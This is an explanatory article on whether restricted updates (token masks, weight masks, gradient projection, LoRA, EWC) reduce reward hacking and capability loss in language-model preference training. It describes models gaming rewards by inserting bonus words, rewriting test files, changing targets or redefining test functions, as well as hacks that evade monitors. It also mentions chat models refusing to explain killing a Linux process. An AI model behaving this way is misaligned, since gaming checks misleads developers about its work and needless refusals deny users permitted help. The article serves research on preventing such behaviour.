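# Does restricting which tokens and weights are trained reduce reward hacking and the alignment tax?

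## What is optimized in preference training, and where an update can be restricted

Preference training adjusts a large language model so that people, or some stand-in for people, rate its responses more highly. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Both preference training and this later reinforcement learning can make the model lose abilities it had before and can teach it to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

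An ordinary training step may change every weight in the network (its adjustable numbers, often billions of them) in response to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) in every response. Researchers have tried to limit this by freezing most of the weights, ignoring most of the tokens, or ruling out certain combinations of weight changes. Whether this reduces reward hacking or the alignment tax depends on what training optimizes and where in the calculation the restriction is applied.

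### Policy, true reward and proxy reward

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability for every possible next token. The standard name for the model under training is the policy, and the usual notation is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ when the weights have the values $\theta$. Because the model writes one token at a time, the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens,

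$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Through this sum, a training signal for a whole response breaks up into signals for single tokens.

The true reward $r^*(x,y)$ is the quality that developers care about. It is almost never available during training, so developers substitute a proxy reward $\tilde r(x,y)$, a score they can compute. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the gap as $r^* - \tilde r$ and trace it to the kind of scorer used. A reward model trained on human comparisons reduces many context-dependent values to one number, which an authoritative tone or tidy formatting can come to dominate. An AI judge has its own blind spots. A program that checks only the final answer gives the same score to a lucky guess with fabricated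 working as to a sound derivation.

### Three ways to train against a proxy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A lead of one point then means a preference probability of about 73%. With the fitted reward model $r_\phi$ in hand, developers train the policy to maximize

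$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy favours responses that were improbable under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

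*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and an unpenalized policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty restricts behaviour by limiting how far the output probabilities move, but it does not restrict which weights change.

Direct methods skip the separate reward model. The starting point for direct preference optimization (DPO) is that the KL-penalized problem has an exact solution,

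$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over all possible responses. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The troublesome term cancels. With the policy under training in place of the optimal one, what is left of the reward is $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, and the loss is

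$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

DPO has no separate reward model, because $\hat r$ acts as an implicit reward. So DPO still has a proxy, which consists of the recorded preferences and the implicit reward learned from them.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected that this implicit reward does not match the way a model generates text, which roughly follows the average log-probability per token. In their DPO runs, only about half of the training pairs ended with the preferred response ahead on that average. Their method, SimPO, makes the average itself, multiplied by a constant $\beta$, the reward and demands a lead of at least $\gamma$. If $a_\theta(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ stands for the average, the loss is

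$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[a_\theta(y_w) - a_\theta(y_l)\big] - \gamma\Big)\Big].$$

Dividing by the length $|y|$ keeps long responses from being penalized merely for having more tokens. The objective has no reference policy or KL term. Meng and colleagues still measured a low KL divergence from the starting model, which they attributed to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the robustness of pretrained models.

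Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from a program, such as one that compares a final answer with the known solution or runs a set of tests. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage from the group's rewards, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$. Every token of a response receives that response's advantage, so training makes the tokens of above-average responses more probable and those of below-average responses less probable. Here too, many implementations for reasoning models switch off the KL penalty, as Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

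### Two separate harms

The alignment tax is the loss of general capability that comes with alignment training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a difference of evaluation scores,

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{after}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests. A model that falls from 70 to 66 has paid a tax of four points on those tests, and might have paid none on others.

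One explanation of such a fall is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. Sun and colleagues build their method on this explanation, but they also list other possible causes, including data selection, badly specified objectives, refusal calibration, optimizer settings and the sensitivity of benchmarks. The cause matters because it affects which remedy would help. Lambert recalls early chat models that refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. Such a model scores lower on helpfulness but may well still know the command, so protecting old knowledge would do little for it.

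The term "reward hacking" has a stricter and a looser sense. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward, and proves that, over all stochastic policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. Almost every proxy is therefore hackable in principle. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines when a particular policy is reward hacking: it has been optimized for the proxy, and its true reward is lower than that of the policy it started from. In experiments on language models, the term often covers any gain in proxy reward from behaviour that does not serve the intended task, whether or not the total true reward falls.

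*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a toy task that illustrates the broader sense of reward hacking and how much it can differ from forgetting. A small model answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and earns 1.0 for a correct answer. On colour questions, it earns a further 0.1 each time it uses "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite", although using these words is not part of the intended task. "A banana is yellow" therefore scores 1.0, and "A banana is indeed yellow" scores 1.1.

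A model that learns to add "indeed" for a bonus has hacked its reward, but it is still right about bananas and may have kept all its other knowledge. (If true reward means correctness alone, this model would not count as reward hacking under the threshold in *Correlated Proxies*.) If developers instead remove the bonus and train on colour questions until the model can no longer add two numbers, the model has forgotten something without exploiting any flaw in the reward. Detecting both problems requires a count of exploits for the first and tests of old abilities for the second.

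### The update as a sum, with four places for a restriction

For a batch of prompts and sampled responses, the policy gradient (the direction in weight space that most quickly raises expected reward) is, up to averaging,

$$g = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each term is the change in the weights that would make one token of one response more probable, scaled by the advantage. The direct methods have gradients of the same form. In DPO, every token of the preferred response has the coefficient $+\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$ and every token of the rejected response has the negative of it, so the coefficients are largest in magnitude for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. SimPO adds a margin inside the $\sigma$ and divides by response length.

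A restriction can enter this sum at four points:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\; P\Big[\, m \odot \sum_{(x,y)} c(x,y) \odot \sum_{t} s_t\, A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. Ordinary training sets $s_t$, $c$ and $m$ to one everywhere and $P$ to the identity. Most methods change only one of the four.

- $s_t$ decides which tokens count.
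- $m$ decides which weights may move.
- $P$ decides which directions in weight space are open.
- $c(x,y)$ decides which examples update which weights.

Developers routinely mask some tokens. When a model calls a search engine or runs code, they leave the returned text out of the loss, since the model did not write it. GRPO also has a clipping rule that stops the gradient for a token whose probability has already moved far enough in the favoured direction during the current batch. Research methods choose tokens by their expected usefulness. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains only on tokens to which the policy gives a below-average probability.

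In SimPO and DPO, the implicit reward is computed from the tokens' log-probabilities, so masking a token also changes the reward being optimized. In GRPO, the verifier scores the complete response regardless of which tokens receive a gradient, so masking leaves the proxy reward unchanged and reduces the number of tokens that contribute to the policy update.

The weight mask $m$ is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight, and is the same for all examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built such a mask by training a model in the ordinary way and recording which weights had changed by the end. They then trained again from the same starting point, setting the gradients of the weights that had not changed to zero before each step. Softer schemes, such as elastic weight consolidation, let every weight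 change but penalize changes to the important ones. The general name for letting some weights change freely while holding others in place is selective plasticity.

A restriction on directions limits how weights can change in combination. In a network with two weights, a weight mask can freeze one of them. A projection can instead forbid the direction in which both rise together, so that one can rise only if the other falls by the same amount, which keeps their sum constant. Sun and colleagues compute gradients on a small sample of general-capability data, collect them into a set of perpendicular unit vectors $U$, and replace each safety gradient $g$ with $g - U(U^\top g)$. This removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along the general-capability directions in $U$.

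The remaining option is to make the mask depend on the data. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets the user specify which data points may update which regions of a network. The masks apply only to the backward pass. Ward and colleagues apply the idea to reward hacking. A monitor flags suspicious responses, those responses update only a set of extra neurons, and the developers delete these neurons after training. Unlike a fixed mask on weights, this method uses information about which responses look bad, which a person or a monitor has to supply.

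In practice, masking and projection can undo each other, because projecting a masked gradient may make frozen weights change again. The widely used optimizer Adam also rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. This can cancel deliberate scaling of the gradient, so Ward and colleagues had to alter Adam.

### LoRA, and why sparse does not mean low-rank

The most familiar restricted update is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper. It leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, frozen and adds a trainable correction:

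$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},\quad r \ll \min(d,k).$$

$A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a correction of rank 2 has 49,152 trainable numbers. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for the tasks they tried on that model.

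LoRA restricts the direction of an update more loosely than projection does. The correction can combine only $r$ patterns at a time, but training can produce any patterns, and LoRA does not designate any particular ability for protection.

An update to a model's weights can be sparse without being low-rank, and low-rank without being sparse. An update is sparse when it leaves most weights unchanged, and Mukherjee and colleagues define sparsity as the share of unchanged weights. The rank of an update is the number of its linearly independent columns, which is also the number of independent directions in which it can shift a layer's output. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, changing only the diagonal alters 4,096 of about 16.8 million entries, yet the update can have full rank. Adding the same nonzero constant to every entry alters all of them, but that update has rank one.

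Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or direct preference training, with no restriction to make the updates sparse. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001. The updates still reached over 99% of the maximum possible rank in the four models whose ranks they report. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. A LoRA update has low rank but usually changes most of the weights in the matrices it modifies. LoRA and ordinary reinforcement learning may therefore both look like "small" changes to a model, but a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

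### Two hypotheses

These methods restrict updates in the hope that doing so will preserve earlier abilities and reduce exploitation of the proxy, which are two separate claims.

There is a direct argument for the claim about abilities. Let $L_{\mathrm{old}}$ be the model's loss on some earlier task. For a small step $\Delta\theta$,

$$L_{\mathrm{old}}(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx L_{\mathrm{old}}(\theta) + \langle \nabla L_{\mathrm{old}}(\theta), \Delta\theta\rangle.$$

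If the step is perpendicular to the gradient of the old loss, the last term is zero and the step does not harm the old task to first order. Developers can also target this restriction at many of the abilities they want to keep, because they know what those abilities are and can collect data on them. But thousands of steps may add up to a change that the approximation does not cover, and abilities missing from the data are not protected. Freezing weights is even less precise, since a network's output depends on all its weights together, and the few that are still trained may affect every old skill.

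The same argument does not apply to exploitation, because a developer rarely has a sample of the exploit in advance and cannot compute a gradient to avoid without one. A fixed mask on weights also does not change which answers are rewarded. Suppose GRPO samples four answers to the banana question, all correct, two of them containing "indeed". The rewards are 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1, with a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the plain answers get an advantage of −1 and the padded ones +1. Wrong and right answers would get the same advantages in a group that was half wrong, so the 0.1 bonus produces as strong a training signal as correctness would. Freezing 90% of the network does not change these advantages.

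The restriction does change which policies training can reach, but that may not favour honesty. Inserting one word is probably easier to learn than getting better at a hard task, so a tight restriction could prevent the real improvement and still allow the trick. The sparsity results are another reason for doubt, because ordinary reinforcement learning already leaves most weights unchanged, and reward hacking still occurs.

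Restricting an update could still reduce reward hacking. If the proxy is reliable near the starting policy and unreliable far from it, any restriction that keeps the policy close should help, just as a KL penalty should. A restriction might also exclude weights or tokens that an exploit depends on. Experiments are needed to test this, and they must compare models fairly, because a restricted model that has learned less overall will usually have learned fewer exploits too.

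## Reduction, delay and displacement of reward hacking

Suppose that by the end of training, an ordinarily trained model exploits a flaw in the reward in 60% of its responses, and a model trained with a restricted update does so in 20%. The restriction may have reduced reward hacking. It may also have only delayed it, if hacking was still rising when training ended, or shifted it to an exploit nobody was counting. Or the restricted model may have learned too little to exploit the flaw more often. Further measurements are needed to tell these cases apart.

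### Four outcomes and their tests

A restriction **reduces** reward hacking if the restricted model exploits the reward less than the unrestricted model while doing the intended task equally well. Comparing the two models at the same proxy reward, or at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, tests this. Comparing them at the same training step can mislead, because the restricted model often learns more slowly.

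The comparison is simple when both rewards are pass or fail. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives a solution file and a test file and may edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. A hack is a response with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Suppose two models each pass the test 80% of the time, but one solves 75% of the problems and the other solves 50%. If every correct answer passes, their hacking rates are 5% and 30%.

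**Delay** means that the restricted run reaches the same level of hacking later. Training for longer, ideally until hacking levels off in both runs, can distinguish delay from reduction. Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheating examples in the 2,000 demonstrations that small models imitated before reinforcement learning. In all three models they tested, hacking rose sharply latest with the smallest share, 5%. In Llama-3.2-3B, every version still ended near 80%. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 5% version levelled off at about 19%, while the 10% and 20% versions reached roughly 45% to 52%. The same change therefore delayed hacking in one model and reduced it in another, and an early evaluation could not have distinguished the two effects. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), some versions of a projection method stayed free of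 hacking only until about step 200, so a test at step 150 would have found no hacking.

**Displacement** is a fall in one kind of hacking matched by a rise in another. Detecting it requires counting types of hacks that the training signal did not cover. In the Countdown-Code experiments, Qwen2.5-7B, which had imitated demonstrations before reinforcement learning, hacked almost exclusively by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which skipped the imitation stage, didn't alter the test but changed the target to a number it could reach. A detector that checked only the test file would have measured a hacking rate of zero for Qwen2.5-3B, although about 60% of its responses were hacks. Displacement is an obvious risk when developers penalize the hacks that a monitor catches, because, as Ward and colleagues point out, undetected hacks still earn high reward. A fixed weight mask could make some hacks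 easier to learn than others, so it also needs to be tested for displacement.

The remaining possibility is **undertraining**, in which the model hacks less only because it has learned less. Measuring task performance in a version of the environment without the loophole can reveal this. Where the true reward is available, as in Countdown-Code, it can also show the problem directly. Khalifa and colleagues added a strict instruction against tampering to the training prompts of their most hack-prone model. Hacking fell below 20%, but the true reward fell to zero. A penalty on detected hacks also brought hacking below 20%, but the true reward recovered and kept improving.

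The measured hack rate also depends on the denominator. On other coding benchmarks, Khalifa and colleagues report hacks as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests. If they divided by all responses, a model that failed every test would have a hack rate of zero.

### The overoptimization curve

The practice of plotting true reward against KL divergence comes largely from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then trained a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which the training did not use. The gold score rose and later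 fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}.$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$, and $d$ measures how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$. $\alpha$ describes the initial benefit of moving, and $\beta$ describes how quickly that benefit shrinks. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL-penalty coefficient in RLHF and DPO.) $\beta$ was smaller for larger proxy reward models, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. The formula probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

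Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gain peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d^*$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$, where the KL divergence is about 20 and the gain is about 1.79.

Now let an ordinary run end at a KL divergence of 64, and let a run with most of its weights frozen reach only 9 in the same number of steps. The gains are

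$$R(8) = 8\,(1 - 0.4 \log 8) \approx 1.35, \qquad R(3) = 3\,(1 - 0.4 \log 3) \approx 1.68.$$

The restricted run has the higher true reward, but both runs lie on the same curve of true reward against KL divergence. Developers could have achieved the same gain of 1.68 by stopping the ordinary run at a KL divergence of 9. With enough further training, the restricted run would also pass the peak and decline. If the restriction reduced overoptimization, the restricted run would follow a better curve, for example with a gain clearly above 1.68 at a KL divergence of 9.

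When Gao and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, training settled at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence did not measurably change, so the penalty worked like early stopping. The proxy score at a given divergence did rise. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across different methods, which is a weakness of matching on KL here. They found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is only about 5.9 for 1,000 responses. A policy can drift in ways that do not affect reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. The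 relationship between KL and reward may well be different when training uses a mask or projection. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, which is a good reason to match on proxy reward as well.

The position of the peak also depends on how much preference data the proxy has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward that grows roughly as

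$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed. The derivation treats the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, but the formula also fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%. Once $K$ is well above $\log M$, moving further adds nothing to the achievable gain, and doubling the data raises $\log M$ by only 0.69. So a restriction that held the policy near this point would cost little, while a tighter one would waste some of what the data could teach. It also follows that a restricted and an unrestricted run should train against the same proxy.

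### The same hump in direct methods

Direct methods such as DPO overoptimize too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, which has a logistic loss, and two related methods, IPO with a squared loss and SLiC with a hinge loss. For each method they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

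With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under loose constraints, models did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula from Gao and colleagues, with win rate in place of gold score, had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. The results also depended on model size and loss function. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO.

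Preference data often favour long answers, and models trained with DPO can exploit this by writing longer ones. When Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length, the relation between KL and win rate changed, but overoptimization remained and may have become worse. Someone who measured only length could have wrongly concluded that the correction had eliminated overoptimization.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that DPO's implicit reward followed response length more closely in small models and under tight KL constraints. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or is kept close to its reference model. They did not vary the number of trainable weights, but if the hypothesis extends to that case, a mask that leaves few weights trainable would favour crude exploits.

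### Dense rewards in a coding environment

Many people expect dense rewards, which give credit for partial progress, to reduce reward hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained the model with GRPO for 400 steps on medium and hard programming problems, sampling 16 responses to each of 16 prompts per step, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. A response could hack the reward by redefining the function that ran the tests. With sparse rewards, a program earned 3 points only if it passed every test, while with dense rewards it earned a share of those points in proportion to the tests it passed.

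Hacking took over slightly later with dense rewards, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the final level was almost the same. The models discovered the hack no later, but hacking then took longer to spread, which Wong and colleagues attribute to the smaller advantage that early hacks received.

A made-up group of 16 responses shows how that can happen. One response hacks the tests and earns 3 points. Under sparse rewards, the other 15 fail and earn nothing, so the mean reward is about 0.19, the standard deviation is about 0.73 and the hack's advantage is about 3.9. Under dense rewards, five of the others earn 0 points, five earn 1 and five earn 2. The mean rises to about 1.13 and the standard deviation to 0.93, so the hack's advantage drops to 2.0. Training then reinforces the hack about half as strongly per sample, but the hack still has the highest score in the group.

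By the definitions above, dense rewards at most delayed reward hacking, and ten seeds are too few to rule out that they had no effect. Performance with the loophole disabled was slightly better under dense rewards, so undertraining does not explain the result. But two dense-reward runs degenerated into endless responses, one of them in an environment without a loophole. Wong and colleagues classify a run as hacking if hacks outnumber correct answers or if correctness falls below half the starting model's rate. A run that has broken down can therefore count as hacking, which is another reason to report task performance separately.

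Training on easier problems had a clearer effect in the same environment. When the starting model could already solve 49% of the training problems instead of 20%, hacking took over in 60% of runs instead of all of them, and about 70 steps later on average. Wong and colleagues extended the easy-problem runs to 800 steps and found almost no change in hacking or performance. Models trained on easier problems also performed better with the loophole disabled. Together, these results are good evidence that easier problems reduced hacking, rather than only delaying it or leaving the model undertrained.

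In *SimHack* (2026), an easy-to-hard curriculum led to earlier hacking than many alternatives, possibly because correct answers were rare in the later, harder batches and competed only weakly with hacks. Sampling more responses per prompt also led to earlier hacking, since a rare exploit was more likely to turn up. A fair test of a restriction therefore has to hold the problem order and the number of responses per prompt constant.

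### More hacking after conservative training

A restriction may also affect what happens after it ends. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained Qwen3-14B in two stages. The offline stage used DPO on a fixed set of preferences, with the coefficient $\beta$ set to 0.310, 1.000 or 2.379. A larger $\beta$ is meant to make training more conservative by holding the policy closer to its starting point. In the online stage, each model was trained on school mathematics problems to raise its average score from three small reward models. The true reward was the share of exactly correct answers.

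Sahoo and colleagues divided each reward by its size at the start of the online stage, then subtracted the true reward from the proxy. They measured the total damage from hacking as the area under the positive part of this gap, which was 31.1 for the smallest $\beta$, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the largest. The most conservative model also crossed their threshold for hacking first.

The evidence for this is weak, though it would be a serious warning about restricted training if it held up. Three numbers unrelated to $\beta$ would be in ascending order one time in six. The gap was also negative for most of the training, which by definition means that true reward had grown more than proxy reward relative to the start, and the damage score ignores these periods. In the run with the smallest $\beta$, the gap reached about −3 million, which can happen only if one of the starting rewards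 used as a divisor was close to zero. This scaling may explain the ranking as much as hacking does.

The proposed mechanism has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a large $\beta$ lowers the policy's entropy (the variety of its outputs) and leaves it with fewer ways to improve without reward hacking. But the measured entropies were nearly identical, at 0.81 to 0.82, and entropy rises with $\beta$ in the derivation in the paper's appendix. The penalty in the online stage also scaled with $\beta$, so the three runs differed in both stages.

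Sahoo and colleagues measured hacking only in the online stage, so their study does not show that conservative training delayed it. The study does raise the possibility that hacking could emerge once a restriction is lifted, which longer training under the same restriction would not reveal. Developers usually train a model in several stages, so a test for delay should continue after the restriction ends.

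### Why a random mask is the right control

Suppose a researcher uses some theory to pick 1% of the weights, trains only those, and finds less hacking than in full training at the same number of steps. The choice of weights may have reduced hacking, or training any 1% may have done so by slowing learning. Training a random 1% distinguishes these explanations. If this lowers hacking as much as training the chosen weights, the choice contributed nothing. The choice matters if training the chosen weights leads to less hacking than training the random ones at equal proxy reward and equal performance without the loophole.

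Random masks are a demanding baseline because models trained with them learn surprisingly well. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used RLVR to train models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics and a sorting task. They drew 20 random masks, each leaving 1% of the weights trainable, and nearly all matched or exceeded full training. Any two masks shared only about 0.5% of the weights that either included. A researcher who had tried just one of these masks, selected by a plausible theory, might have mistaken its success for confirmation of that theory.

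Adewuyi and colleagues attribute the result to the small number of directions in weight space that noticeably affect the policy, about 44 in one of their analyses. Training a large enough random set of weights can move the model along all of them. They measured task accuracy, not reward hacking, but if an exploit also lies along those directions, a model trained with a random mask should still be able to learn it.

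Adewuyi and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times higher for the 1% masks than for full training. At the lower rate, a masked model would probably have learned less and might have looked safer for that reason alone. Masked runs also collapsed more often, so the control needs more than one random mask. The masks being compared should have the same number of trainable weights in each layer, since random masks spread across the network did better than training only the first or last layer. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) does this when it compares a mask chosen by theory with a random one of the same layer-by-layer sparsity.

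Training on a random subset of tokens is an even clearer control. If each token stays in the update with probability $p$, and the loss of each kept token is divided by $p$, the average update equals the full one, as *Not all tokens are needed (NAT)* (2026) proves for GRPO. The updates are noisier, however, and at $p = 0.2$ gradients become roughly $1/\sqrt{0.2} \approx 2.2$ times as large. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), training on a random 20% of tokens lagged behind full training on training reward but recovered much of full training's performance on held-out benchmarks. Since a random token mask keeps the incentive to hack unchanged on average, any fall in hacking under it must come from noisier or slower learning. A method that selects tokens by some theory therefore has to reduce hacking more than a random mask does.

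## Selective plasticity in continual learning

Most theories about which weights to train come from continual learning, which studies how a network can learn tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. When developers can train on data from all tasks together, the network forgets little, because every step takes every task into account. Continual learning deals with cases where the old data are unavailable or too large to keep repeating. Preference training is often such a case, since it starts from a model that has already learned from a very large corpus.

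*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts continual learning methods into three families. Rehearsal methods store or generate old examples and mix them into the new training. Regularization methods restrict changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Architecture-based methods set aside separate weights for each task. The last two are forms of selective plasticity, and many methods in these two families need an estimate of which weights an old task depends on.

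### Elastic weight consolidation

The standard estimate comes from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They treat training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. If the data consist of an old task $A$ and a new task $B$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{constant}.$$

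The first term on the right is the negative of the new task's loss. The old data appear only in the second term, the posterior distribution over weights after task $A$, which serves as the prior for task $B$.

Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a neural network, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian centred on $\theta_A^*$, the weights at the end of the old task, and treats the weights as independent. The log-density of a Gaussian is quadratic, so the prior becomes a sum of squared distances from the old weights, each multiplied by a precision. A high precision means that the old data constrain that weight tightly.

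For the precision, EWC uses the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_A^*}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\bigg|_{\theta=\theta_A^*}\right)^2\right].$$

To estimate $F_i$, one takes an old input, samples an output from the old network, measures how strongly the log-probability of that output responds to a small change in weight $i$, squares the result and averages over many inputs. Near a minimum of the old loss, $F_i$ approximates the loss's second derivative, so it measures how quickly the old task suffers as the weight moves. The complete training loss is

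$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for the more important weights.

EWC complements the gradient projection that Sun and colleagues use in safety training. Projection removes first-order increases in the old loss, but there are none at a minimum of that loss. The EWC penalty approximates the second-order increase that remains.

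### The penalty with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, with an old optimum at $(0,0)$ and Fisher values of 10 and 0.1. The old-task loss is $\tfrac12(10a^2 + 0.1b^2)$, so moving $a$ away from 0 raises it 100 times as much as moving $b$ by the same amount. The new-task loss is $\tfrac12(a+b-2)^2$, which is zero whenever $a+b=2$.

Plain gradient descent from the origin uses only the new task's loss. The derivative of that loss with respect to each weight is $a+b-2$, so the weights rise together and stop at $(1,1)$. The new-task loss is then zero, but the old-task loss is $\tfrac12(10+0.1) = 5.05$, nearly all of it due to $a$.

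With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 1$, training instead minimizes

$$\tfrac12(a+b-2)^2 + \tfrac12(10a^2 + 0.1b^2).$$

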